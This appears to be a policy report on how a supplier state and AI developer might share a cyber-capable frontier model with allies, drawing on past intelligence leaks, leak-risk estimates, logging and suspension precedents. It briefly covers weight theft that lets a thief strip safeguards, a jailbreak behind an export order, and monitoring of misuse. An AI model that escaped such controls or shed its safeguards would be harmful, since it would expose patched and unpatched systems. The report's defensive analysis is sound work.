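The cables contained frank remarks about allied leaders, and Collins cited news reports of a "chilling effect" on relations with some of America's closest allies. The Pentagon then stopped about 88% of SIPRNET computers from copying data to removable media, such as CDs, and began issuing smart cards to identify each user. The State Department took its cable database off the network but kept sending cables to more than 65 agencies by other routes. At the hearing recorded in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* (2012), Senator Joseph Lieberman warned that a return to hoarding information would be too blunt a response.

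These reforms did not stop Edward Snowden, a contractor who ran computer systems for the NSA in Hawaii. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) found that he began mass downloads in July 2012 and removed about 1.5 million documents. As an administrator, he could search colleagues' drives, and some colleagues gave him their login details. His job involved moving large amounts of data, so the copying triggered no alert. His employer reported him to NSA security on June 5, 2013, the day the first news story appeared and nearly 11 months after the downloads began.

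The published documents exposed British operations and American spying on European institutions. The committee's review is hostile to Snowden, and its staff did not interview him, but much of its account of the failed controls comes from NSA records. The committee concluded that fairly simple measures, such as requiring a second person to approve transfers to removable media, would have prevented the theft or greatly reduced it. The White House's *Near-term Measures to Reduce the Risk of High-Impact Unauthorized Disclosures* (2014) ordered agencies to adopt that rule by the end of the year. Progress was slow, and in August 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the NSA still had not effectively reduced the number of users with special privileges.

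Jack Teixeira, a computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, needed access to a top-secret network to maintain it, but did not need to read the intelligence on it. He began posting secrets on the chat platform Discord around February 2022, and the FBI arrested him about 14 months later. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) found that people in his unit knew of up to four incidents of suspicious behavior. Three of those people deliberately withheld details from security officials, partly because they feared an overreaction. Nobody monitored what the night shift printed.

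The leaks included intelligence on Russia's war in Ukraine, as Stars and Stripes (2023) reported, and revealed American spying on South Korea, an ally. The Air Force responded with tighter rules on access to classified data, according to MeriTalk.

### Leaked tools

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began offering hacking tools stolen from the NSA. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out* reports that the NSA had used it for more than five years, although some officials worried about the havoc it could cause if it leaked. Schneier writes in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* that the agency alerted Microsoft when it realized it had lost the tool. Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

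On May 12, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service (NHS). Health officials counted 6,912 canceled appointments and estimated the total at more than 19,000. The patch had been available for 59 days, but every infected NHS organization had unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. A security researcher prevented worse damage that evening by activating a "kill switch" in the program.

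Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools, so it is unclear whose access they exploited or which control failed. The Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison* describes Harold Martin, an American who took classified material home over two decades, but prosecutors never linked him to the Shadow Brokers, according to DW. The NSA may also have lost one of its tools by using it. Symantec's *Buckeye* found that another espionage group was using a variant of an NSA tool by March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. If that group captured the tool during an NSA operation, stricter control of NSA staff would not have prevented the loss. The main public reform came in November 2017, when the White House published the charter for deciding which flaws to keep secret.

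The CIA lost hacking tools in the leak known as Vault 7 after an employee took at least 180 gigabytes of data in spring 2016 from the network where the agency developed them. CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) found that users shared administrator passwords, that most of the sensitive tools were not compartmented, and that nobody monitored what users did. The agency learned of the theft about a year later, when WikiLeaks announced it. The task force wrote that the CIA might still not have known if the employee had given the data to a foreign state instead.

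The Vault Seven leak forced the CIA to shut down some intelligence operations, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Schneier's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*. It also exposed a tool for listening through television sets that the CIA had developed with Britain's MI5. The task force recommended separating tools and staff from each other and strictly enforcing need-to-know, and it criticized the tool developers for not planning how to respond if their tools leaked.

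Manning, Snowden, Teixeira and the CIA employee were all Americans with access through the US government, so excluding allies would not have stopped them. Peter Williams, however, is Australian. According to Lawfare, he had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency before he joined the business that became the cyber division of L3Harris, an American defense contractor. He stole at least eight exploit components meant only for the US government and select allies and sold them to a Russian broker, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026) puts the company's estimated loss at $35 million. A ban on foreign staff would have stopped Williams, but refusing to share the tools with allied governments would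 not have.

### Weights, accounts and outputs

An AI model program can leak in three ways. Someone can steal the weights, misuse an account, or pass on outputs such as exploits.

| What leaks | Can the supplier stop its use after discovery? | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | The thief can run the model, remove its safeguards and copy it |
| Use of an account | Yes, often within minutes | Exploits the user has already saved |
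| Exploits or descriptions of flaws | Only by getting the flaws patched | Every system whose owner has not installed the patch |

No single patch can counter stolen model weights the way one can counter a leaked tool like EternalBlue. But the supplier could give its allies emergency access to the model so they could find and fix flaws before the thief exploited them. The thief would still need powerful computers to run the model, and the theft would matter less once open models caught up.

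Developers probably can't yet stop a determined state from stealing weights. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, said in October that AI companies' defenses would not stop a hostile state from taking their models. The article does not give his evidence. But Anthropic itself said in May 2025 that its newly adopted security standard was not meant to stop the most sophisticated state attackers, though its security may have improved since. A supplier that refuses allies access in order to protect the weights therefore guards against only part of the risk.

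Accounts are much easier to deal with once somebody notices the misuse. In April, though, outsiders reportedly used Mythos Preview through a contractor for two weeks before the press revealed it. After closing an account, the host should find out which exploits the user obtained and warn the makers of the affected software. The NSA's warning to Microsoft about EternalBlue led to a patch before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, but many hospitals did not install the patch in time.

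### How the number of partners changes the risk

If each partner has an independent 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance that at least one of n partners has one is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 10% for 5 partners and 45% for 30. The 2% rate is only illustrative, because nobody knows the true rate.

Partners' risks are also unlikely to be independent, since many will use the same login software or security contractor. Suppose half of each partner's risk comes from a shared weakness with a 1% chance of affecting all of them in the same year. Suppose also that a shared host has a 3% chance of a leak of its own.

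| Assumption | At least one leak, 5 partners | At least one leak, 30 partners |
|---|---|---|
| Independent 2% risks | 9.6% | 45.5% |
| Half of each partner's risk comes from a shared weakness | 5.9% | 26.8% |
| Independent 2% risks, plus a 3% risk at a shared host | 12.3% | 47.1% |

The expected number of partner leaks is about 0.6 a year in every case with 30 partners. Linked risks make a year without any leak more likely, but they also create a 1% chance that all 30 partners leak at once. They therefore require a plan that can handle many simultaneous leaks, such as replacing every partner's login keys within a day.

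Shared hosting protects the weights better than giving each partner a copy, though it looks bad in the table because the table counts every leak equally. If 30 partners each held a copy with a 2% risk of theft, and the developer's own copy had a 3% risk, the chance of losing the weights somewhere would be 47%. If all the partners used the developer's copy remotely, the chance would stay at about 3% no matter how many joined. But a thief who broke into the host might get every partner's data.

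Severity can matter more than the number of partners. Say a misused account does 1 unit of harm, an escaped exploit 10 and stolen weights 200. A hosted partner's 2% risk might consist of 1.5% for a misused account and 0.5% for an escaped exploit, while for a partner with its own weights it might be 1%, 0.5% and 0.5% for the three kinds of leak. The expected harm per partner is

hosted: 0.015 × 1 + 0.005 × 10 = 0.065

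with weights: 0.01 × 1 + 0.005 × 10 + 0.005 × 200 = 1.06

The expected harm from thirty hosted partners would then be about 2 units a year, compared with 5.3 from five partners that hold the weights. The larger group is safer in this example as long as stolen weights do at least 66 times as much harm as a misused account.

Adding partners also protects more systems. Suppose each partner is responsible for 1,000 important organizations, such as hospitals and power companies. If attackers would otherwise break into 3% of them each year, and access to the model halves that rate, each partner avoids 15 break-ins a year. Going from 5 partners to 30 then prevents 375 break-ins and adds 0.5 expected leaks, which reduces break-ins overall unless the average leak causes more than 750. WannaCry infected 637 NHS organizations in England and many more organizations elsewhere, so one such leak could outweigh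 a year's gains. Most leaks would do far less damage, especially if partners stored few exploits.

The benefit per partner should also fall as the group grows. Early partners will find many of the flaws in widely used software, and everyone can install the resulting patches, so later partners will mostly gain protection for software that only they use. If a country has little software of its own, sending it patches may protect it almost as well as giving it access, with less risk.

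### Logs, limits and markers

If the host logs who used the model, when they used it and what they used it on, it can more easily spot misuse and work out what leaked. The CIA could not determine the scope of Vault 7 because it had no such record. Logging may also deter some people, as two Pentagon officials told Congress after Manning's leak, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2012). But Snowden copied the NSA's files even though he knew the agency logged activity on its networks. After his leak, the White House told agencies to store records of administrators' actions where those administrators couldn't reach them. A model's host should also keep the logs of its own staff's actions out of their reach, because they may have access to both the weights and the partners' data.

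Someone also has to investigate the alarms, and most of them are likely to be false. Suppose 15,000 people have access and 15 of them misuse it in a given month. If a monitoring system flags 90% of the misusers and 1% of everyone else, it will flag about 14 misusers and 150 innocent people. Roughly 11 of every 12 alarms would be false, so the host shouldn't automatically cut off everyone the system flags. It could first ask the partner whether the work was authorized, and pause only the most dangerous tasks in the meantime.

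Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default, which is too short for investigating a slow leak. Manning's leak took nearly four months to come to light, Snowden's took 11 months, and the Vault 7 and Teixeira leaks took about a year or more. In each case, a 30-day log would have lost the earliest evidence before anyone started looking. Keeping everything for years would be dangerous in a different way, because the log would also list the partner's weaknesses. The CIA made a similar mistake by leaving old data open to its tool developers indefinitely. A reasonable compromise would be to delete most requests and answers after 30 days but keep a record of the user, time, target and type of output for at least two years. The partner could keep the full text for longer on its own computers.

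Rate limits work better against theft of weights than against misuse of accounts. A cap on requests slows an attacker, but it also slows a hospital that is urgently checking its systems. A cap on how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights barely affects ordinary users, because text answers are tiny compared with the weights. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and 10,000 users each receive 1 megabyte of text a day, the servers need to send out only 10 gigabytes a day. With a cap of 20 gigabytes a day, sending out the whole model would take at least 100 days, which would give the host time to notice. The CIA's experience suggests that large files are harder to steal. Its task force thought WikiLeaks had probably not obtained the folder of finished tools, partly because several terabytes were harder to move. A cap on outgoing data would not stop someone from physically removing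 a storage device, so the host must also control who can enter the server room.

A planted marker is a harmless difference or decoy that helps investigators trace a leak. The supplier could vary the wording slightly in each partner's copy of a report, or add a decoy file that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. If partners held copies of the weights, each copy could carry its own hidden signature. A marker in each copy of the NSA's tools might have helped to identify the Shadow Brokers' source. But a marker can't retrieve leaked material, and it shows only whose copy escaped. That partner might have suffered a break-in, so the supplier shouldn't treat a marker as proof of guilt. The supplier should also tell partners that it uses markers, though not necessarily where, because discovering them by accident would damage trust.

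Access reviews, in which managers regularly check who still needs access and remove everyone else, are cheaper and probably more useful. Managers should also check what kind of access each person needs. Teixeira did not need to read the reports on the network he maintained, just as a technician who maintains a model's servers does not need to read a partner's searches. If accounts expired after three months, the partner would have to justify each one again, although managers might just renew the whole list. Reviews also depend on people reporting what they see, so partners should give their staff a way to contact security officials without going through a supervisor who might want to keep a problem quiet.

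## Refusing, suspending and restoring a partner

Supplier governments have cut partners off over leaks, but also over a warship, a missile system and an argument in the White House. Some of these cuts ended within a day and others lasted for decades. An ally that plans its defenses around a foreign AI model needs to know why they happened and why some lasted so much longer than others.

### New Zealand, 1985

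On February 4, 1985, New Zealand refused a visit by the USS Buchanan, an American destroyer. Prime Minister David Lange had won office on a promise to keep nuclear weapons out of the country's ports, and the US Navy would not say which ships carried them. The United States cut its visible military and intelligence ties with New Zealand within days, according to NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to New Zealand*.

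Secretary of State George Shultz explained the purpose of the cuts in a memo to President Ronald Reagan, now in the Reagan Library's *ANZUS* file, named after the defense treaty among Australia, New Zealand and the United States. Shultz thought the cuts alone were unlikely to change New Zealand's policy. He mainly wanted to show other allies that they could not refuse their duties and keep the benefits. He also wanted to let New Zealand return, so the United States imposed no economic sanctions. It canceled exercises and visits, but the guidelines attached to the memo let New Zealanders finish training already under way and allowed some talks about the safety of New Zealand's forces.

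Lange told the Los Angeles Times, in *Lange Says U.S. Cuts Back New Zealand Military Ties*, that the United States would share less raw military intelligence. The United States had promised to keep supplying intelligence important to New Zealand's own security, though American officials would presumably decide what that included. In October, Reagan kept the cuts in place "subject to further review as necessary". For arms sales, he moved New Zealand from the group of very close allies to the group of other friendly nations, according to the National Security Council's *U.S. Policy on the New Zealand Port Access Issue* (1985).

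Historians disagree about how much intelligence New Zealand lost. *The Phantom Eye* (Battersby and Ball, 2023) compares accounts ranging from an almost complete stop to a modest reduction. In one account, British and Australian agencies undermined the ban by passing on their own intercepts, and even the NSA quietly helped. In another, Australian agencies had to brief American and New Zealand liaison officers separately, and a new category of "four eyes only" material appeared. New Zealand's intelligence archives are mostly closed, so nobody can settle the question yet.

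Sources also disagree about when the ban ended. Battersby and Ball date New Zealand's full return to 2006. RNZ's *US-NZ intelligence links fully restored last year* (2010) reports a leaked American cable that dates it to August 29, 2009, with a note that officials should not acknowledge it publicly. The United States let New Zealand's warships back into its bases in 2012, according to ADST, an archive of American diplomatic history. The United States eventually gave up its condition, since New Zealand still has its nuclear ban.

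### Four more recent cuts

On May 22, 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at a concert in Manchester. American officials leaked details of the investigation, and two days later the New York Times published forensic photographs from the scene. British police stopped sharing information about the bombing with the United States. DW reported that they resumed the next day after receiving what Mark Rowley, Britain's top counterterrorism officer, called "fresh assurances". Prime Minister Theresa May planned to remind President Trump that intelligence sharing "is built on trust", according to The Irish Times' *UK shares data with US again after Manchester leaks*.

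Turkey helped build the F-35 and planned to buy 100 of them, but it also bought the S-400, a Russian air defense system. American officials feared that the system's radar would help Russia learn to detect the jet. In early June 2019 the Pentagon gave Turkey until the end of July to give up the S-400. Russian equipment began arriving on July 12, and the White House removed Turkey from the program five days later. Congress then prohibited delivery of the jets unless Turkey gave up the system. At the end of 2025 Turkey was still out of the program, though it remained in NATO and had American nuclear bombs on its soil.

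The United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine on March 5, 2025, days after Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky argued publicly, and resumed it on March 11, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire with Russia. Reports differed on whether warnings of Russian missile attacks continued during the pause. An American agency also suspended Ukraine's accounts on a portal for commercial satellite images, which is probably the closest precedent for cutting off a partner's access to a hosted model. Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region lost ground rapidly that week, but they were already in trouble there, so it is hard to say how much the pause contributed.

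In November 2025, CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean. British officials reportedly considered American strikes on the boats illegal and did not want to be complicit. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the story false, and the British government declined to comment on intelligence matters. If the report is right, Britain withheld the information because of how the United States was using it, which fits the 1961 promise about purpose.

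| Case | How long it lasted | What continued | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 1985 | 21 to 24 years for intelligence | Some intelligence, and training already under way | The United States dropped its condition |
| Manchester, 2017 | About a day | Sharing on other subjects | American assurances |
| Turkey, 2019 | More than six years | NATO membership | Not ended by late 2025 |
| Ukraine, 2025 | Six days | Disputed | Ukraine accepted a ceasefire proposal |
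| Britain, 2025, as reported | Unknown | Apparently most other sharing | Unknown |

### Why some cuts lasted

The Manchester pause was short because Britain wanted a promise to stop leaking, and the Americans gave up almost nothing by making it. Ukraine had to concede more, but it relied on American intelligence to fight its war and could not hold out for long. New Zealand faced no such pressure because Lange's policy was popular, no enemy was close, and other agencies partly made up for the loss. Washington also lost little from the cut, since it had little interest in the South Pacific at the time.

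To meet the American demand, Turkey would have had to get rid of an expensive weapon it had bought from Russia, and a promise would not have been enough. Once Congress had written that condition into law, a president who wanted to repair relations with Turkey could not simply restore the jets. By contrast, the administration had started the Ukraine pause on its own authority and could end it the same way.

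Five cases are weak evidence, especially since secrecy probably hides others. But the June export order fits the same pattern. Commerce had acted without Congress, and Anthropic could meet its demands, so the order lasted only 18 days. Even so, Glasswing's members in allied countries were still waiting when it ended, because lifting a ban does not by itself restore access.

### Exclusion by rank

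A supplier can also refuse to offer a partner its closest terms. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden led to reports that the NSA had targeted German Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. Germany already cooperated with the NSA and belonged to a looser group of 14 countries, the Five Eyes and nine other European states. It now sought a promise that the United States would not spy on it, and press reports said it was interested in terms closer to those of the Five Eyes. Washington refused, and President Barack Obama said in early 2014 that the United States had no such agreement with any country.

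Germany had some leverage of its own. In 2015, after reports that its foreign intelligence service had helped the NSA search for European targets, Germany demanded a justification for each internet search term the NSA supplied. When the NSA did not provide the justifications, Germany reportedly withheld internet intercepts for several months. It did not gain a higher rank. Five Eyes membership came out of wartime history, so Germany could not qualify by improving its security or sharing more.

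The United States tried a more formal ranking in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule. The rule covered exports of advanced AI chips and divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners were in the top group and faced few limits. Most other countries were in the middle group, with caps on the computing power they could import. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes were in the bottom group and could get almost none of the chips.

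The top group included only 10 of the EU's 27 members. Poland, Estonia and Portugal were in the middle group even though all three were in NATO, and the European Commission objected to the split. The rule also required licenses to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with an exception for companies based in the top group. It exempted models whose weights anyone could download. The rule did not restrict the use of a model over the internet, so it would have let Estonia use a hosted model as freely as Germany.

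The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The Commerce Department complained that the rule insulted dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Because the rule ended so early, nobody found out whether countries in the middle group would have improved their security to get better terms or bought chips elsewhere.

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues that the June order pointed toward a different kind of ranking, in which countries get different versions of the same hosted model. A supplier can change this ranking at any time, without shipping or recalling anything. Allies would then have to keep negotiating over how good their model is and how quickly they could lose it.

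### What allies did after the June order

European governments had been asking for access well before June 12. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank objected that Mythos had found flaws in systems European banks relied on, but no European institution could see the findings, as The Next Web reported. Because of the June order, Europeans now also wanted a guarantee that they would keep whatever access they got.

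They did not get one. Later that month Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign up to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. His main request was guaranteed access to American chips and models, but he came home without even an informal promise, according to *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (Reiners, 2026). The EU joined anyway. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told other G7 leaders that the order showed the danger of relying on American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*.

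Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized the security experts' open letter. It had more than 40 signatures by the Sunday after the order, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 by Tuesday, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes the signatories as both American and allied. They wanted the government to restore access to the models and commit to an open and scientific way of assessing AI risks, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The administration lifted the order about two weeks later but publicly credited Anthropic's security work, so the letter's influence is unclear.

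On July 7, the European Commission presented a plan for AI and cybersecurity, according to Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026). The German Marshall Fund says the plan aims to improve Europe's ability to evaluate models and to create a structured way to get secure access to them. ENISA waited three months for Mythos 5 but had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after that model's release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Both developers were American, so an ally's wait evidently depended on more than its nationality.

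Allies also announced alternatives. A group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK said they would design a "fully sovereign" British frontier model, and the European Commission proposed measures to build up European computing and AI. RUSI doubts that such efforts will bring real independence. The June order can't have caused all of them. The French bank BNP Paribas had already expanded its work with the French developer Mistral to prepare for models like Mythos, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

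The German Marshall Fund also points to French and German intelligence agencies replacing the American company Palantir with European suppliers. These decisions show a wider unease about American technology, but they are weak evidence about the effects of the June order. Palantir's software analyzes data and is not a substitute for Mythos, and an intelligence agency can't choose a replacement for Palantir's software in a couple of weeks.

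### What analysts predicted

Several analysts expect the restrictions to drive users toward Chinese open models. Reiners thinks their appeal in Europe "may prove irresistible", and RUSI expects developing countries in particular to look elsewhere. This is plausible because such models are cheap and no foreign government can switch off a downloaded copy. But none of the analysts names a European government that has moved its cyber defense to a Chinese model, which would be much stronger evidence than these forecasts.

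So far the EU has acted more as Chicago Policy Review predicts, bargaining for better American access while building its own capacity. It joined Pax Silica within weeks of the cutoff and kept negotiating for Mythos. The Council on Foreign Relations warned in June that allies would not adopt American models if Washington kept restricting them without notice. ENISA's decision to test two American models in September suggests that the warning was too strong, at least for an agency with few comparable alternatives.

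Allies may achieve more by bargaining together. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) made this case for middle powers on June 3, nine days before the order, and the EU and Canada have since been working on a closer partnership. The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over AI export controls before they cause another crisis. Such a group could handle a planned restriction, but it would probably have been too slow for a letter that took effect on a Friday evening.

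### The case for an immediate cutoff

The supplier has good reason to keep the power to suspend a partner without notice. In AISI's hardest test, GPT-6.2 Astra typically broke into the network in about 15 hours, so even one day's notice could give criminals who have taken over a partner's account time for a serious attack. Notice would also prompt a dishonest partner to save as many exploits as possible before the account closed.

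The power to cut access also makes the supplier more willing to grant it. A government that had to give a year's notice before closing an account would treat each approval almost like a transfer of the model's weights, and would approve far fewer partners. Such a rule would be meant to protect allies, but it might leave a cautious ally with no access.

The ally replies that it can't plan around a defense it may lose without warning. If a power company uses a model to check every software change, it may hire fewer specialists and stop paying for older tools. If it then loses access to the model, it may be worse off than if it had never used it. Military planners have the same problem on a larger scale, because they have to decide years ahead which skills to keep.

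Such access still has some value. A flaw that a hospital repaired in May stayed repaired when Anthropic switched the models off in June. With one 19-day shutdown a year, a model would also be available 95% of the time. If the shutdown and a three-day cyberattack each came at a random time that year, they would have only about a 6% chance of overlapping.

The timing of a suspension may not be random. Washington stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine during a war and a political dispute about how to end it, when Ukraine needed the intelligence most. A partner can safely use a model that could be cut off to clear a backlog of old flaws, with little danger if access stops, but it would be reckless to rely on it as the only means of responding to an attack.

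Reiners argues that European fears of a "kill switch" are overblown, because the June order was a hasty reaction to a jailbreak and the United States has less self-destructive ways to put pressure on allies. He is probably right about the motive for the order. But allies lost access in June even though nobody was trying to punish them, and the Ukraine pause shows that the United States will sometimes cut off a partner to change its policy. A promise not to use the models for coercion would address cutoffs meant to pressure allies, but not cutoffs made for other reasons, as in June.

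### Notice, scope, reasons and return

Long notice periods work best for political disputes and would make no sense for a stolen login. In August 2019, during a quarrel over trade and wartime history, South Korea told Japan that it would end their agreement on sharing military intelligence. The agreement required 90 days' notice, which gave American officials time to press both sides. South Korea suspended its decision hours before the agreement would have expired. The Mutual Defence Agreement requires a year's notice, which gives Britain even longer to change an American president's mind or prepare for the agreement to end.

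The scope of a suspension matters as much as its speed. In 2017 Britain withheld the files from one investigation but kept sharing everything else. The United States let New Zealanders finish their courses. The June order, by contrast, ended up shutting out even Americans. If the government allows it, a host can be much more precise by closing one account, blocking exploit writing for one organization, or moving a whole country to the safeguarded version while still sending it patches.

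Partners also need written reasons for a refusal or suspension so that they know what to fix. American disclosure officers must already explain a refusal to share intelligence, yet Anthropic had to work out from conversations why Commerce had sent the June letter. The supplier may not want to reveal how it learned of a problem, but it can usually write a tearline, a summary that leaves out sources and methods, such as "An account at your energy ministry sent exploits to an outside server on Tuesday."

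The supplier should also say what would end the suspension, which would depend on the cause. "Fresh assurances" were enough after Manchester because the two governments had cooperated for decades and Britain could easily stop sharing again. For a jailbreak, a tested filter is a better condition, since an outside body such as AISI can check it.

| Cause | Notice | What could continue | What could end the suspension |
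|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has taken over an account | None | Access for the partner's other users | New login keys and a review of what the account obtained |
| A jailbreak works for every user | None for the tasks it unlocks | Other work, and patches | A filter that independent testers have checked |
| A partner may have leaked exploits | None for exploit writing | Safeguarded access and warnings of attacks | An inspection and repairs to the weak point |
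| The governments disagree about policy | Several months | Everything until the notice runs out | An agreement between the governments |

A supplier can call a policy dispute an emergency to justify suspending a partner. It could make this less tempting by having every emergency suspension expire after, say, 14 days unless a senior official renews it and gives reasons. The supplier would lose little, because it could renew any suspension it still needed. Officials might renew suspensions out of habit, but a suspension with no expiry date continues even if nobody reviews it. New Zealand's suspension under Reagan's 1985 directive had no expiry date, and nobody fully ended it for at least two decades.

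RUSI also asks what recourse a country has if the supplier denies it access. An American court is unlikely to help an ally against a national security order, but the developer may have more standing to object. Microsoft has promised its European customers that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend their cloud services. An AI developer that made a similar promise would normally still have to suspend access while the case went on, but the lawsuit would at least force the government to defend its reasons before a judge.

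Chicago Policy Review suggests that allies should accept common security standards, report incidents and limit onward transfers in return for better access. This would give the supplier fewer reasons to act suddenly. It would also help a suspended partner show that it was ready to return, because the two sides would already have agreed on what counted as good conduct.

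## A complete scheme, tested against the failures

Researchers and governments have proposed parts of such a bargain, but most of them say little about which allies should get which model.

### What others have proposed

The promote, manage or deny approach comes from *Asymmetry by Design*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published in May 2025. It doesn't rank countries. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, turns the approach into advice for the US government. It recommends negotiating agreements with developers that cover future models as well as current ones, so that important American users (agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators) keep their access as models improve. An ally would benefit at least as much from an agreement that covers future models, since Anthropic had already replaced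 Mythos 5 by the time ENISA got it.

*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) does include allies. It argues that restricting a model only gives governments time, which they will waste unless they pick the defenders that most need help, turn the model into tools that a water utility can run, and send engineers to install them. OpenAI has proposed extending its trusted access program to allied democracies over time. Ee and Kraprayoon support this but warn that an account and some free usage won't be enough for an organization with no one to act on the results.

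Allies also have something to trade. Giambertoni's RAND Corporation report, *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* (2026), points out that American AI hardware benefits from research at ASML, the Dutch maker of chip manufacturing machines. It calls European doubts about depending on the United States "a legitimate response to accumulated asymmetry". The German Marshall Fund says export controls on advanced AI can't work without Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which all supply the chip industry.

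Governments have been vaguer. Days after the June export order, G7 leaders meeting in France discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The EU's July plan contains nine measures on testing models, gaining access to them and managing flaws, but no new legislation, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. In late August, the interior and security ministers of the Five Eyes promised to work with industry on "enabling timely access to frontier models". Their communiqué, the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), sets no deadline or procedure. Six days after the meeting, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for American organizations only.

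Since then, allies have mostly made agreements with each other. In October, Britain and Canada promised to share information about the most advanced models and explore coordinated evaluations (UK Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). On November 12, Britain and Norway signed a statement of intent to explore joint testing and secure hosting for public services (Teige, *Norway and Britain’s AI Pact*, 2026). Such agreements could save each country from repeating the other's tests, but they can't give either one access to an American model.

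### An illustrative scheme

The following scheme is an illustration, and no government or company has adopted it. It combines practices from intelligence sharing, nuclear cooperation and the developers' own programs.

| | Findings only | Safeguarded hosted use | Permissive hosted use | Joint evaluation before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the partner gets | Warnings, workarounds and patches | The public version of the model | The version with fewer safeguards, for work on the partner's own systems | An unreleased model, with safeguards on and off |
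| Eligible partners | Any country that runs the affected software, unless it is likely to use a warning to attack | Organizations in any country that is not under an American arms embargo | Named defenders in countries that protect what they receive, report leaks and fix flaws quickly | Government testing institutes in countries that qualify for permissive use |
| Vetting | One verified contact at the national cyber agency | The developer's ordinary identity check | The national cyber agency inspects the organization and vouches for up to 75 users | A security agreement between the governments, and cleared staff |
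| Hosting | The host runs the model itself | The developer's cloud | The developer's cloud, with confidential computing for sensitive systems | Isolated computers under the developer's control |
| Marking of outputs | TLP:AMBER until the patch is out, then TLP:CLEAR | The user's choice, except that unpatched flaws in other people's software go to the maker | Exploits stay inside the organization, and flaws in shared software go to the maker within a day | No onward release without the consent of both governments and the developer |
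| Logging | A list of who received what | The developer's usual logs | Full requests for 30 days, and the user, time, target and type of output for two years | A full log that both governments can inspect |
| Suspension | Only for details of unpatched flaws, and only after a leak | One account at a time, or one type of task for everyone if a jailbreak works | Immediate in an emergency, for up to 14 days. A policy dispute requires 90 days' notice | Immediate in an emergency, for up to 14 days. A policy dispute requires 90 days' notice |

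No tier includes the model's weights. The tiers apply to kinds of work, so one country can use all four. Britain's AISI could evaluate an unreleased model while a British hospital used the safeguarded version and a village water company only installed patches.

The supplier state would decide which countries qualify for permissive use and would publish its criteria. An official would have 60 days to answer a country's application and would have to explain any refusal in writing. Approval would cover future models too, so countries would not have to reapply every few months. Within an approved country, the developer would choose the organizations. The supplier state would review only requests to rehearse attacks on critical infrastructure, and would have two weeks to do so. Each organization would confirm its list of users every three months, which fits the time-bound access that Hurel and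 colleagues recommend for outside testers.

A three-person panel would hear appeals, with one member from the supplier state, one from the partner and one from another ally whom both sides accept. The panel could overturn a developer's refusal but not a national security decision, because no American administration would accept being overruled on national security. The official who made such a decision would still have to answer the panel in writing within ten days.

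A model would start in joint evaluation, where American and allied testers would have it at the same time for up to 30 days. It would then go to every organization with permissive access on the same day, regardless of country. An official could delay the release by 30 days at a time, with a signed explanation. Once an open-weight model performed comparably in tests by both AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, the permissive version would move down a tier within two weeks. Anyone who passed the developer's ordinary identity check could then use it. Given AISI's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Mythos 5 might already be close to moving down, though the testers would probably want evidence from more than three cyber ranges.

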